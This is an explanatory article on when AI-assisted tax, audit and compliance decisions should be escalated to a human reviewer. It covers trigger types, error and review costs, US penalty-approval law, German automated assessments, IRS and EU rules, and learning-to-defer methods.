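# When AI-assisted decisions in tax, audit and compliance should go to a human reviewer

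## What an escalation rule decides

Tax authorities, accounting firms and banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare tax returns, choose which returns to audit and screen transactions for signs of crime. Software can finish much of this work alone, but some cases need a person. An escalation rule determines which cases are escalated, meaning passed from the automated system to a person who decides them. The condition that causes an escalation is called a trigger.

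In an invented example, an AI system has prepared a US income tax return for the owner of a dental practice, who pays tax at a flat 30 percent. Three entries could justify stopping the return before filing. The owner deducts $400,000 for new equipment, which cuts the tax by $120,000. The owner also sold shares for $60,000, and nothing in the file shows what they cost. Finally, the return claims a $20,000 deduction that one federal appeals court has allowed and another has refused. Neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court for the owner's region has ruled on it.

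An amount trigger fires when the money at stake exceeds a set sum. It would stop the equipment deduction even if every invoice is in order and the system has applied the law correctly. A facts trigger fires when a fact the decision needs is missing or two stated facts conflict. The share sale sets it off because the purchase price is missing, and the owner's taxable gain can't be calculated without it. A contested-law trigger fires when the outcome depends on a legal question that competent legal authorities answer differently and none has settled. The $20,000 deduction depends on such a question. A question doesn't count as contested if a regulation plainly answers it, even if the answer takes a long time to find.

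One trigger cannot replace another here. An amount trigger set at $50,000 of tax would send the equipment deduction to a reviewer, but not the other two entries.

### Errors and who pays for them

An escalation rule can fail in two ways. It can miss an escalation, so that a wrong decision takes effect without review, or it can make a needless escalation, sending a reviewer a case the system had decided correctly. An escalation that turns out to be needless may still have been reasonable. For example, a $120,000 tax saving may deserve a second look even if it proves to be right. Four quantities determine how much these failures cost.

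| Symbol | Meaning | On the dentist's return |
|---|---|---|
| L, error loss | The cost, in money, of a wrong decision that takes effect | $15,600 of excess tax if the shares cost $52,000 and the system enters zero |
| r, review cost | The cost of one human review, including delay | An accountant's hour, plus the wait for the owner's reply |
| e, system error rate | The probability that the system's decision in a case is wrong | High for the share sale, low for well-documented equipment |
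| h, reviewer error rate | The probability that the decision is still wrong after human review | Low for the share sale if the reviewer can get the broker's records |

Suppose a firm's system prepares 1,000 returns and gets 40 wrong, so e averages 4 percent. The firm's rule sends 100 returns to reviewers, and 25 of those are wrong. The other 15 wrong returns are missed escalations, and 75 of the reviews are needless. At $150 a review, the needless ones cost $11,250. If the reviewers correct 20 of the 25 errors and introduce none, h is 5 percent and 20 wrong returns take effect instead of 40. Better reviewing could remove at most five of those 20. Catching the other 15 would require a better trigger or more escalations. The trigger in this example is better than random selection, since e averages 25 percent among the returns it picks and under 2 percent among the rest. A given review is worth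 its price if the loss it prevents exceeds r.

L also depends on whose losses the designer counts. If the system enters a purchase price of zero, the dentist overpays and may never find out, whereas a wrong equipment deduction means the treasury collects too little. A weak model for audit selection hurts both taxpayers and the treasury. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, cites officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) who warned that without good models the IRS would be less able to raise revenue and to avoid audits that end in no change to the tax.

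Advisers face a separate risk. Danny Werfel, a former IRS commissioner, writes in The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation* that when an error traceable to AI leads to penalties or interest, the preparer faces liability for a return they signed but did not fully verify. The law is unclear on how blame divides between the preparer and the software vendor. The IRS has already put some of the burden on firms through preliminary guidelines that call on them to exercise due diligence on AI outputs (Gaetano 2026, *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*).

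A bank's false alarm can harm a client who has done nothing wrong. If the bank freezes the account, the client cannot pay rent or wages until somebody clears the alert. A bank that counts only its own fines and staff costs will leave that harm out of L, and its rule will lead it to freeze too many accounts.

When reviewers are scarce, each needless escalation takes time that another case needed, a loss that their wages don't fully reflect. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that over 4,000 hires in 2026 left its headcount mostly unchanged. Its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for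 ranking returns, because the program might no longer have the staff to conduct the audits.

### What AI does in this work in 2026

Software now drafts whole tax returns. *Ready to Review*, a Thomson Reuters product page, describes two agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own. One extracts data from the client's documents and last year's return, looks for gaps and checks the information. The other runs the data through a tax engine and resolves the engine's error and warning messages, passing on only those that need a person, then produces a draft. Thomson Reuters (2025) reports that an early customer estimated saving about an hour on each simple Form 1040, the standard individual return.

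The limits matter for the dentist's shares because the purchase price is often in a consolidated 1099, the combined statement in which a broker reports a client's investment income and sales. The accounting firm WCG objects in *AI Tax Prep in 2026* that the product cannot read these statements. WCG noted that the vendor planned to add support for them in November 2026. Other vendors promise more autonomy. Bramwell (2026) reported in *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent* that TaxGPT advertises an agent that completes returns from start to finish "without a human touching the keyboard".

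In audit selection, a model usually gives a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to pursue the case. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO. Of the 43 aimed at tax compliance and fraud, 18 were in operation. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

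These selection models also depend on auditors, because each finished audit shows whether the score was right. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave too little data to train new models or retrain old ones when tax law changes. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) had already concluded in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that the agency could make more use of audit results.

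In compliance screening, software similarly checks many records and flags a few for a person to review. GAO found that two IRS systems monitor activity on the agency's own computers for anomalous or suspicious behaviour, and that officials review what the AI flags before deciding whether to investigate. Banks screen transactions for money laundering in the same way.

### Three arrangements for human involvement

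People often describe all of these systems as having "a human in the loop", but that phrase covers arrangements that work quite differently.

An escalation rule may require a person to approve every decision. In the product described in Thomson Reuters' *AI for tax preparation*, a professional reviews each draft, with links back to the source documents. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, likewise stresses that its AI does not file automatically and that a human makes the final decision, according to Accounting Today's *Intuit infuses Credit Karma, TurboTax with AI agents*. In principle a reviewer sees every error, but as volume grows each return gets less scrutiny, even though the sign-off procedure stays the same on paper. The Tax Adviser lists this risk as "control dilution". Opaque models add another difficulty. In *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*,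 Nathwani (2024) argues that an officer who must explain such a model's decision can only reverse-engineer a reason for it.

A person may instead receive selected cases, while the remainder take effect with no human look at all. This is escalation.

An escalation rule can also send a decision to a person only if the taxpayer appeals. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, uses computer programs to identify taxpayers who have missed the filing deadline, calculate penalties that start at a fixed £100, and send the notices. Taxpayers challenged these penalties in a string of cases between 2013 and 2019. Nathwani separates these mechanical decisions from those that require an officer to weigh several factors, such as whether to open an enquiry into a return. Appeal suits mechanical decisions better, because the person who receives a late-filing penalty usually knows whether the return was late. It works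 badly for the dentist's shares, because taxpayers will not appeal an overpayment they don't know about and won't want to appeal an underpayment.

Legal writing has terms for human involvement in algorithmic decisions, but they do not separate the three arrangements. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. Others use "on the loop" for a person who oversees the process and "off the loop" for a process with no human involvement or oversight. The definition of "in the loop" covers a person who approves every decision, even one who merely rubber-stamps them, and a person who receives only selected cases. It arguably also covers some appeals, if the review comes before the decision takes effect.

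Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that a person added to a machine supplies whatever the machine lacks. They cite sixteen known instances in which Tesla's software switched off its autopilot less than one second before a crash, leaving the driver no time to act. A return that reaches a reviewer an hour before the filing deadline presents much the same problem. They also point out that a person may be there for purposes other than catching mistakes, such as explaining decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected or taking responsibility. L, r, e and h measure only the correction of errors, so a review that looks needless by those measures may still serve one of the other purposes.

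Escalation triggers are needed only when a person reviews selected cases, because someone must then decide in advance which cases to select. If a person approves every case, there is nothing to select, and if review happens on appeal, the affected person chooses whether to request it. Any review the law requires comes before this selection. Real systems often combine these arrangements. An accountant may approve every return while software selects which diagnostics to show, so an escalation rule operates within each return. In audit selection, an official approves every audit, but a return with a low score may never reach an official. Human review therefore protects the taxpayer facing an audit, but not the treasury when the model scores a bad return as safe.

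### Why low confidence is not enough

One shortcut is to escalate whatever the system is unsure of. Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to an answer, and some can abstain (refuse to answer), which usually leads to escalation. The score is useful only to the extent that the system is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is correct on nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90 percent confidence.

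Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score doesn't show why the system is unsure. Suppose the system reports 60 percent confidence in three figures on the dentist's return: the gain on the shares, the year's depreciation on some older equipment, and the disputed deduction. The gain depends on the purchase price, which the owner or the broker can supply but a more capable model cannot. A tax engine can recalculate the depreciation without anyone's help. The disputed deduction requires a legal judgment about whether to claim it and how to explain the risk to the client, which neither more documents nor more computing will settle. A firm that sends all three to its senior tax lawyer pays r three times. It gets almost nothing from the review of the share sale, because the lawyer doesn't know the purchase price either and h stays close to e.

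High confidence can be just as uninformative. A system that fills the blank purchase price with zero will subtract correctly and may report near certainty about the result. The Tax Adviser describes related failures in which software misreads a form and the error flows into the return without triggering an obvious warning. On a contested legal question, a system trained mostly on one court's side of the dispute may report complete confidence. Calibration is hard to measure on such a question because there is no agreed answer to check the system against until an authority settles it.

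The score also doesn't reflect how much money is at stake. A 1 percent chance of error on the $120,000 equipment saving has an expected loss of $1,200, while a 40 percent chance of error on a $50 fee has an expected loss of only $20. Yet a rule based only on confidence would send the fee to the reviewer and file the equipment deduction without review. A designer can keep the score and also record the cause of the uncertainty, such as which field was empty, which calculation failed its check, or which rulings disagree, so that the case can go to someone able to resolve it.

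## Find the reviews that the law requires

Some reviews are compulsory, and a designer has to find them before setting any threshold based on costs. For example, when an IRS employee proposes a penalty, US law requires a supervisor to approve it before the IRS can impose it. If the penalty is $200, the chance that it is wrong is 2 percent, and the review costs $150, then skipping the review has an expected loss of $4. A rule based only on costs would therefore skip a review that the law requires.

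For each legal rule, the designer needs to find out what triggers the review, who must carry it out, and what happens if nobody does it. A missing approval can cancel a US penalty, but a German tax assessment issued without a required check stays in force until someone contests or corrects it.

### Supervisory approval of US tax penalties

Congress added section 6751 to the Internal Revenue Code in 1998. Under subsection (b), the IRS cannot assess a penalty, meaning formally record it as owed, unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who made the initial determination has personally approved it in writing. A higher official whom the Treasury designates may approve it instead. The requirement depends on the kind of decision, so it applies whatever the size of the penalty and however sure the employee is.

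Congress wanted supervisors to approve penalties because it was worried about bargaining as well as mistakes. *IRS Administrative Policy and Recent Litigation Weaken Supervisory Approval Requirement for Penalties*, from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office for taxpayers inside the IRS, describes an appeals court's reading of the legislative history. The court concluded that Congress wanted to discourage agents from threatening unjustified penalties to make taxpayers settle. Measuring only corrected errors would therefore undervalue this review. The Treasury doubts that the abuse is common, and points out that no court has ever found an IRS employee using a penalty as a bargaining chip.

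The current rules are in IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), a regulation for penalties assessed on or after December 23, 2024. The deadline for approval depends on the route the penalty takes:

- If the taxpayer cannot take the penalty to the US Tax Court before assessment, the supervisor must approve it before the IRS assesses it.
- If the IRS includes the penalty in a notice that the taxpayer can challenge in the Tax Court, the supervisor must approve it by the day the notice is mailed.
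- If the IRS first raises the penalty during a Tax Court case, the supervisor must approve it by the day the agency asks the court to impose it.

The Tax Court has applied earlier deadlines in some cases, a dispute that belongs with contested legal questions.

These deadlines can fall late. In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer agrees to a penalty and signs the examination report before the supervisor approves the penalty. The supervisor's later approval still meets the requirement because it comes before assessment. The supervisor can still stop a wrong penalty at that stage, but the taxpayer has already negotiated without knowing whether a supervisor would approve it.

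The regulation also defines the immediate supervisor by function, as anyone responsible for reviewing another person's penalty proposals, without an intermediary's approval. Some commenters wanted to limit the role to whoever supervises the employee's overall work. The Treasury refused because IRS employees often have several supervisors for different parts of an examination, and the approver should know the penalty issues in the case.

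A review can satisfy these rules and still be a poor check. The approval needs no signature or particular words, as long as the circumstances show that the writer meant to approve. Commenters asked the Treasury to require digital signatures with automatic timestamps, but it declined. Courts have also been lenient. One appeals court accepted a stamp in place of a handwritten signature, and the Tax Court refused to let a taxpayer cross-examine an agent and a supervisor because the file already contained written approval. Since the law ensures that a supervisor approved the penalty but not that the supervisor studied it, a designer should not assume that h, the reviewer error rate, is low just because section 6751(b) applies.

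If nobody approves a penalty in time, the IRS loses it, although the taxpayer still owes the underlying tax. The Taxpayer Advocate cites an appeals court ruling that, when a taxpayer disputes a tax bill, the IRS must show that it complied with the approval requirement. An inspector should therefore look for a dated approval in each file. Without one, the government loses even a penalty that the taxpayer deserved, which was one of the Treasury's main reasons for rejecting stricter formalities.

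### When software proposes the penalty

Section 6751(b) exempts some penalties by name, including those for late filing, late payment and underpaid estimated tax. It also exempts any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". Under the 2024 regulation, a penalty meets that description if an IRS computer program automatically generates the notice that proposes it.

To see how the exemption works, suppose the dentist leaves the share sale off the return. The broker reports the $60,000 of proceeds to the IRS, whose Automated Underreporter program compares returns with reports from third parties and finds the mismatch. The program has no purchase price, so it treats all $60,000 as gain. It proposes $18,000 of extra tax and a 20 percent penalty of $3,600 for a substantial understatement, and gives the dentist 30 days to respond. If the shares cost $52,000, the missing tax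 is only $2,400, and this penalty would not apply because it requires an individual's understatement to exceed a threshold of at least $5,000.

Whether a supervisor reviews the $3,600 penalty depends on the owner's reply. If the owner sends the broker's records to dispute the gain, and an IRS employee considers them before the agency assesses the penalty or issues a formal notice of deficiency, the penalty no longer counts as automated. A supervisor must then approve it in writing if the employee still wants to impose it. A request for more time does not trigger this requirement. In the regulation's example, a taxpayer asks for and receives an extension but never writes again. Software issues the notice of deficiency with the penalty in it, and nobody has to approve the penalty.

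One commenter objected to the condition that an employee must consider the taxpayer's reply. The commenter argued that the IRS could ignore the reply, and the penalty would still count as automated and be exempt from approval because nobody had read it. The commenter proposed dropping the condition, so that the taxpayer's challenge alone would end the exemption.

The Treasury gave three answers. First, how the IRS handles correspondence is a policy matter outside the scope of a regulation that only interprets section 6751(b). Second, IRS policy already calls for full and fair consideration of evidence against a penalty, which should prevent the conduct that worried the commenter. Third, as the IRS explained, if no employee has considered the case, nobody has bargained with the taxpayer or made an initial determination. No employee's supervisor could then give approval, so requiring it would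 disrupt the automated process and would not fit the text of the statute.

The third answer is a fair reading of the statute, but it oddly gives a taxpayer a second person's review if an employee rejects their evidence and none if their letter sits unopened. The internal policy should prevent this, but a breach of the policy does not restore the approval requirement. A taxpayer whose letter went unopened can still petition the Tax Court, normally within 90 days of the notice of deficiency, but that takes more effort than writing the letter did, and many people would not bother over a $3,600 penalty.

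A designer can go further than the regulation by escalating every challenge when it arrives, whether or not anyone has opened it. This matters more once software sorts the mail. If a program misclassifies the dentist's letter about the purchase price as a request for more time, no employee considers the evidence and the penalty stays automated. The sorting program needs its own checks and a measured error rate, because its errors can prevent a review that the law would otherwise require.

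The Taxpayer Advocate objects more broadly to automated penalties for negligence. Negligence depends on whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to comply, and the penalty doesn't apply to someone who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. The Underreporter program cannot detect those facts. Instead, the IRS programmed it to infer negligence when, two years in a row, a taxpayer left out income that third parties had reported. A taxpayer with a good excuse must then contact the agency to have the penalty removed. The Advocate recommended that Congress require a supervisor's approval for every negligence penalty.

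The Advocate also cites a 2013 study by the same office, which found that self-employed taxpayers who received accuracy-related penalties by default, or who appealed them, complied less well in later years. This is weak evidence against automation, since people who ignore or fight notices may already differ from other taxpayers. The argument about facts is stronger, because a mismatch between two income reports can show that tax is missing but not why. When commenters objected in 2023 that certain penalties should always get supervisory review, the Treasury replied that its regulation only defined which penalties were automated, not which ones should be.

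Commenters also recommended which employees should be able to approve certain penalties above a dollar threshold. The Treasury rejected these recommendations as outside the regulation's scope and as a laborious formality that the statute does not require. Section 6751(b) does not tie review to the size of the penalty, and a large penalty does not need a more senior reviewer.

### Automated tax assessments in Germany

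Human approval is the default for US penalties, whereas Germany makes automation the default for the whole tax assessment. Section 155(4) of *The Fiscal Code of Germany* (English translation) allows tax authorities to make, correct or cancel assessments fully automatically unless a case gives reason for an official to handle it personally. The provision came from a modernisation act that took effect on January 1, 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the reform.

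The code expressly includes one such cause. Under section 150(7), any tax return that could lead to a fully automated assessment must have a section or data field for information that the taxpayer thinks an official should deal with. Under section 155(4), an entry in this field is a cause for an official to process the case. The wording is open-ended, so there can be other causes.

In Germany, the dentist could use the field to report a missing fact, such as purchase records that the broker has lost, or a contested legal question, such as the return's position on the $20,000 deduction. But a taxpayer who has overlooked a deduction won't mention it, and one who has invented a deduction has good reason to leave the field empty. Some people will also cause needless escalations by writing things that don't require an official. The field is still cheap to build, and it lets officials correct mistakes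 before the decision takes effect, which costs less than an appeal.

Section 88(5) covers the cases that taxpayers do not flag themselves. It permits tax authorities to use risk-management systems, software that judges which returns need further investigation. Authorities should take cost-effectiveness into account when they use these systems, but the section sets minimum requirements:

1. The system must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively.
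2. Officials must review the cases that the system picks out as needing review.
3. Officials must be able to select cases for comprehensive review themselves.
4. The authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its objectives.

German law in effect lets cost influence the number of reviews but not eliminate any of these four. It does not define how many random cases are enough. The code also forbids the authorities to publish details of the systems if doing so could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation, so taxpayers cannot find out whether a particular sum will trigger a review. Secrecy makes evasion harder, since someone who knew the threshold could stay just below it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

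*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit court of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, describes how the filter works. If the filter finds nothing worth checking, the authority can issue the assessment electronically without an official reading the return. If it finds a risk, such as an item the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's, it produces a note for the official. Officials are generally supposed to work through only those notes.

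Under this last practice, a return can count as reviewed even if an official checked only some of its entries. Suppose the filter flags a German dentist's first share sale, and the official checks the sale but not the equipment deduction on the same return. An error in the deduction then takes effect without review. Counting errors by entry would correctly record this as a missed escalation, while counting them by return would wrongly record it as the reviewer's failure. The random cases are meant to catch such errors, because officials must look beyond the filter's notes when they review them.

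Officials have not always done these reviews well. The Bavarian state audit court (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof) found shortcomings in how officials handled randomly selected cases, and in June 2023 the state parliament's budget committee asked the government to report on specific improvements. The court's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* records the finance ministry's reply in November 2024 that it had taken such measures. When a poor review misses an error in a random case, the error goes uncorrected and the authority may also conclude that its filter works better than it does.

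These sections of the code set no special penalty for a missed review. An assessment the software issued despite an entry in the free-text field still takes effect, and a taxpayer who disputes it has to object within the deadline. The assessment notice must explain how to object. Taxpayers are unlikely to object to paying too little, so the treasury bears the loss if the missed review would have uncovered an underpayment.

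The code has procedures for other kinds of uncertainty that need not involve an official. If the authority cannot determine the tax base, it must estimate it under section 162. If the interpretation of a tax law is before the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, the authority may assess the tax provisionally under section 165 and change it after the ruling. Software can attach standard provisos to assessments in bulk if the tax administration has ordered this in general instructions. A provisional assessment doesn't settle the disputed question, but it keeps the taxpayer's case open with very little work.

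Under section 91 of the code, the authority should normally let people comment before it issues a decision that affects their rights, particularly if the decision departs significantly from their tax return to their disadvantage. But it may skip this step when it uses automated systems to issue decisions, so it might not ask a taxpayer about conflicting facts.

### The IRS policy on high-impact AI

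The American and German statutes apply to individual decisions, while the policy the IRS (2026) issued in February, section 10.24.1 of its internal manual, applies mainly to systems. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy or access to government services. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it informs or influences whether a taxpayer is audited or which parts of a return the audit covers.

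A high-impact system needs seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for the people who use it, additional human oversight and accountability, remedies or appeals, and consultation with users and the public. A separate assurance team must check these practices before the responsible official accepts the risk. But the policy does not name a reviewer for each audit decision or require a person to look at returns that the model scores as safe, so a designer still has to decide which cases people will see.

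The official responsible for a system can also rebut the presumption by documenting that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. The agency's data chief reviews that determination, and a board makes the final decision. If an auditor makes the final choice from a ranked list of returns, an official can argue that the principal basis is the auditor's judgment, not the ranking, even though the ranking determines which returns the auditor sees. The test therefore creates an incentive to add a person at the end, because doing so could free the system from other safeguards.

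The Treasury's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver needs a written risk assessment and a new certification every year. If high-impact AI does not perform adequately, the responsible official must plan to stop using it until it complies, and the IRS must end its use altogether if proper mitigation is impossible. But courts have generally held that the manual gives taxpayers no enforceable rights, so a taxpayer can't have an audit canceled just because the IRS skipped one of the seven practices.

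The policy is much stricter about individual outputs from generative AI, which produces text and other content. Employees may not use an output in government business until a person has directly reviewed it to confirm that it is true. Every output therefore needs approval, not just selected cases that are escalated. An employee who breaks the rule can face discipline up to removal from federal service. If a language model drafts audit findings at the IRS, its designer can use triggers to direct a reviewer's attention within a draft, but not to let some drafts through unread.

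GAO found in March 2026 that two IRS fraud-detection tools automate a decision without prior human review. One decides whether to grant relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged for a risk of identity theft. The other pauses a refund when a return may involve identity theft, and an employee then reviews the risk factors and decides whether to release the money. The pause may well be reasonable, since recovering a refund from a thief is hard, but an honest taxpayer has to wait for an employee to do the review. If the agency included that wait in L, it could see how quickly the review needs to happen.

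GAO's findings also suggest that the IRS may not always know where its policy applies. The agency suspended its central reviews of AI systems in March 2025, then restored some of them for high-impact uses in its February 2026 policy. Meanwhile, the team that oversees AI governance had lost over three-quarters of its staff. The agency's inventory left out several AI tools that criminal investigators used, and it had a single entry for an audit-selection model that had spread from research to two other business units. GAO argued that separate entries would let the IRS judge whether each use was high-impact. IRS officials disagreed because all the uses had a similar goal. GAO generally did not assess how well the 2026 policy works. An inspector should start by comparing the inventory with the systems staff use, because an unlisted tool may never receive the required checks.

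### European data protection and AI law

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applies if the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A tax assessment has legal effects, and a bank's refusal of an account may well be significant enough. A company that receives an automated tax bill cannot rely on the right, because it belongs only to individuals.

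The article has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tax authorities normally rely on the third, and the regulation's preamble gives monitoring tax evasion as an example. Germany's section 155(4) is such a law, and its safeguards include the free-text field and the right to object.

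Article 22 can apply even when a human nominally makes the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency made an automated decision when it calculated a person's probability of repaying a loan, if a lender drew strongly on that score when deciding whether to make a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that a bank's staff follow almost without exception. It is less clear whether it covers a score used to select taxpayers for audit, because an audit only starts an investigation and may not affect the taxpayer significantly enough.

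European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely confirms whatever the system recommends does not meet that standard. If an organisation does not provide proper human involvement where the article requires it, the person affected by the decision can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and may claim compensation. Companies can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

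The EU's AI Act of 2024 bases its oversight rules on the type of system. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification, the Act doesn't require a person to confirm every output. An escalation rule can therefore be part of lawful oversight, provided the overseers can also intervene in cases the rule didn't select.

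Most AI in tax administration falls outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include tax assessment or audit selection as such. Its preamble says that systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, and neither should those intended for financial intelligence units analysing information under anti-money-laundering law. But AI that a tax authority uses to evaluate evidence in a criminal investigation may fall under the law enforcement category, and AI that it uses to decide on welfare benefits may fall under the public assistance category.

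Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest. A designer whose system is on the list should check the date in the current consolidated text. The date makes little difference for an ordinary assessment or audit-selection tool in a tax office, where Article 22 and national tax law matter more.

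### Legal triggers and the designer's choices

These laws mostly require human review based on the kind of decision, the kind of system or the behaviour of the person affected. None of them sets a sum above which a human must review a case, or requires review because competent authorities disagree about the law. Missing or conflicting facts trigger a review only indirectly, when German risk software flags them or when a taxpayer notices a mistake and points it out. The table sorts the rules by trigger, and its last three rows list triggers that the law leaves to the designer.

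| Trigger | Rule | Who must review | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An IRS employee proposes a penalty | US section 6751(b) | The immediate supervisor or a designated higher official, in writing | The IRS cannot assess the penalty |
| A taxpayer challenges an automated penalty and an employee considers the reply | 2024 regulation under section 6751(b) | The supervisor, if the employee keeps the penalty | The IRS cannot assess the penalty; if no employee considers the reply, the penalty stays automated |
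| The taxpayer fills in the free-text field | German sections 150(7) and 155(4) | A tax official | The assessment takes effect unless the taxpayer objects |
| Risk software flags a return, or an official selects it | German section 88(5) | A tax official | The assessment takes effect, and the treasury bears any undetected underpayment |
| Random selection | German section 88(5) | A tax official, comprehensively | The system falls below the statutory minimum |
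| AI influences the choice of audits | IRM 10.24.1 | People with an oversight role, but no named reviewer for each case | The IRS must fix or stop the system, unless it has a waiver |
| An IRS employee uses generative AI output | IRM 10.24.1 | The employee who uses it | The employee may face discipline |
| A solely automated decision significantly affects an individual | GDPR Article 22 | A person able to change the decision, unless a law with other safeguards authorises automation | Complaint, compensation or a fine |
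| An organisation uses a high-risk AI system | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained overseers, but not for every output | A fine, once the duties apply |
| Large amount at stake | None of these rules | The designer decides | No legal consequence under these rules |
| Missing or conflicting facts | Only indirectly, through a risk flag or the taxpayer's own action | The designer decides in all other cases | No legal consequence under these rules in those other cases |
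| Contested legal question | None of these rules; Germany permits a provisional assessment | The designer decides | No legal consequence under these rules |

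## Set the threshold from the costs of error and review

Where the law leaves the choice open, a designer can decide whether to escalate a case by comparing two average costs. If the system acts alone, it is wrong with probability e, and a wrong decision costs L, so acting costs eL on average. A review costs r every time. The decision is still wrong after review with probability h, which adds hL on average. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

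eL > r + hL

Subtracting hL from both sides gives the rule:

(e − h)L > r

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. Dividing by L gives a threshold for the system's error rate, so a decision should go to a reviewer when e > h + r/L.

Suppose a review costs $90 and leaves 2 percent of decisions wrong.

| Error loss L | r/L | Escalate when e exceeds |
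|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| $12,000 | 0.75% | 2.75% |
| $120,000 | 0.075% | 2.075% |

Raising L from $1,200 to $12,000 cuts the threshold by more than two-thirds. Another tenfold rise hardly changes it, because the threshold can't fall below h. If the reviewer errs as often as the system, review prevents no loss, however much money is at stake. If L is below about $92, a $90 review costs more than it saves on average, even when the system is certain to be wrong.

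If the reviewer never errs, h is zero and the rule becomes e > r/L. This is Chow's rule. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject inputs instead of classifying them. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) expresses the idea in terms of confidence. If declining to answer costs a fraction c of what an error costs, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. For instance, if a review costs one-fifth as much as an error, the system needs 80 percent confidence to act.

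Under Chow's rule, estimates of e must be accurate near the threshold but can be rough elsewhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system that requires 80 percent confidence will act whether the true figure is 88 or 96 percent. In tax work, though, the threshold changes with L, so a designer needs good estimates across a fairly wide range.

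### Where the reviewer does better

Because the rule depends on the gap between e and h, a case can be hard for the system and still not justify a review. Suppose two entries on a tax return each have a loss from error (L) of $1,200 and a review cost (r) of $90. On a share sale with a missing purchase price, the system errs 10 percent of the time, while a reviewer who can phone the broker errs 1 percent of the time. The review prevents an average loss of $108, which is more than it costs. On a long depreciation calculation, the system errs 15 percent of the time and a reviewer working by hand errs 12 percent of the time, so the review prevents an average loss of only $36. If cases were chosen only by the system's uncertainty, the depreciation calculation would be reviewed first.

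Learning-to-defer methods use machine learning to estimate both error rates from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag train on records that contain the facts, the right answer and the expert's answer. Their system has a classifier, which proposes an answer, and a rejector, which assigns the case to either the classifier or the expert. If review is free and all errors cost the same, the best policy is to send a case to the expert whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Adding the cost of review gives the rule above. The expert may also have information that the software lacks, and the rejector has to learn where this helps without seeing that information.

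Researchers disagree about whether to train the classifier and the rejector together. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple classifier that faces two groups of cases, one of which the expert already handles perfectly. Trained alone, the classifier has to fit both groups and does badly on both, but training it with the rejector lets it concentrate on the group that the expert won't see. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object that a classifier trained this way will perform worst on the cases it usually sends to reviewers. If reviewers are off sick, the software has to decide those cases itself. This is a serious objection for a tax office with seasonal staff, and separate training looks safer there.

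Alves and colleagues tested separate training on financial fraud alerts. Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each alert, then assigns the alerts to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It needs only one analyst's past decision per alert, which suits most offices because they rarely have several people decide the same case. The method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent across the scenarios tested. But the nine analysts were simulated, because the researchers had no large dataset of decisions by several real people. The saving in a real fraud team could be quite different.

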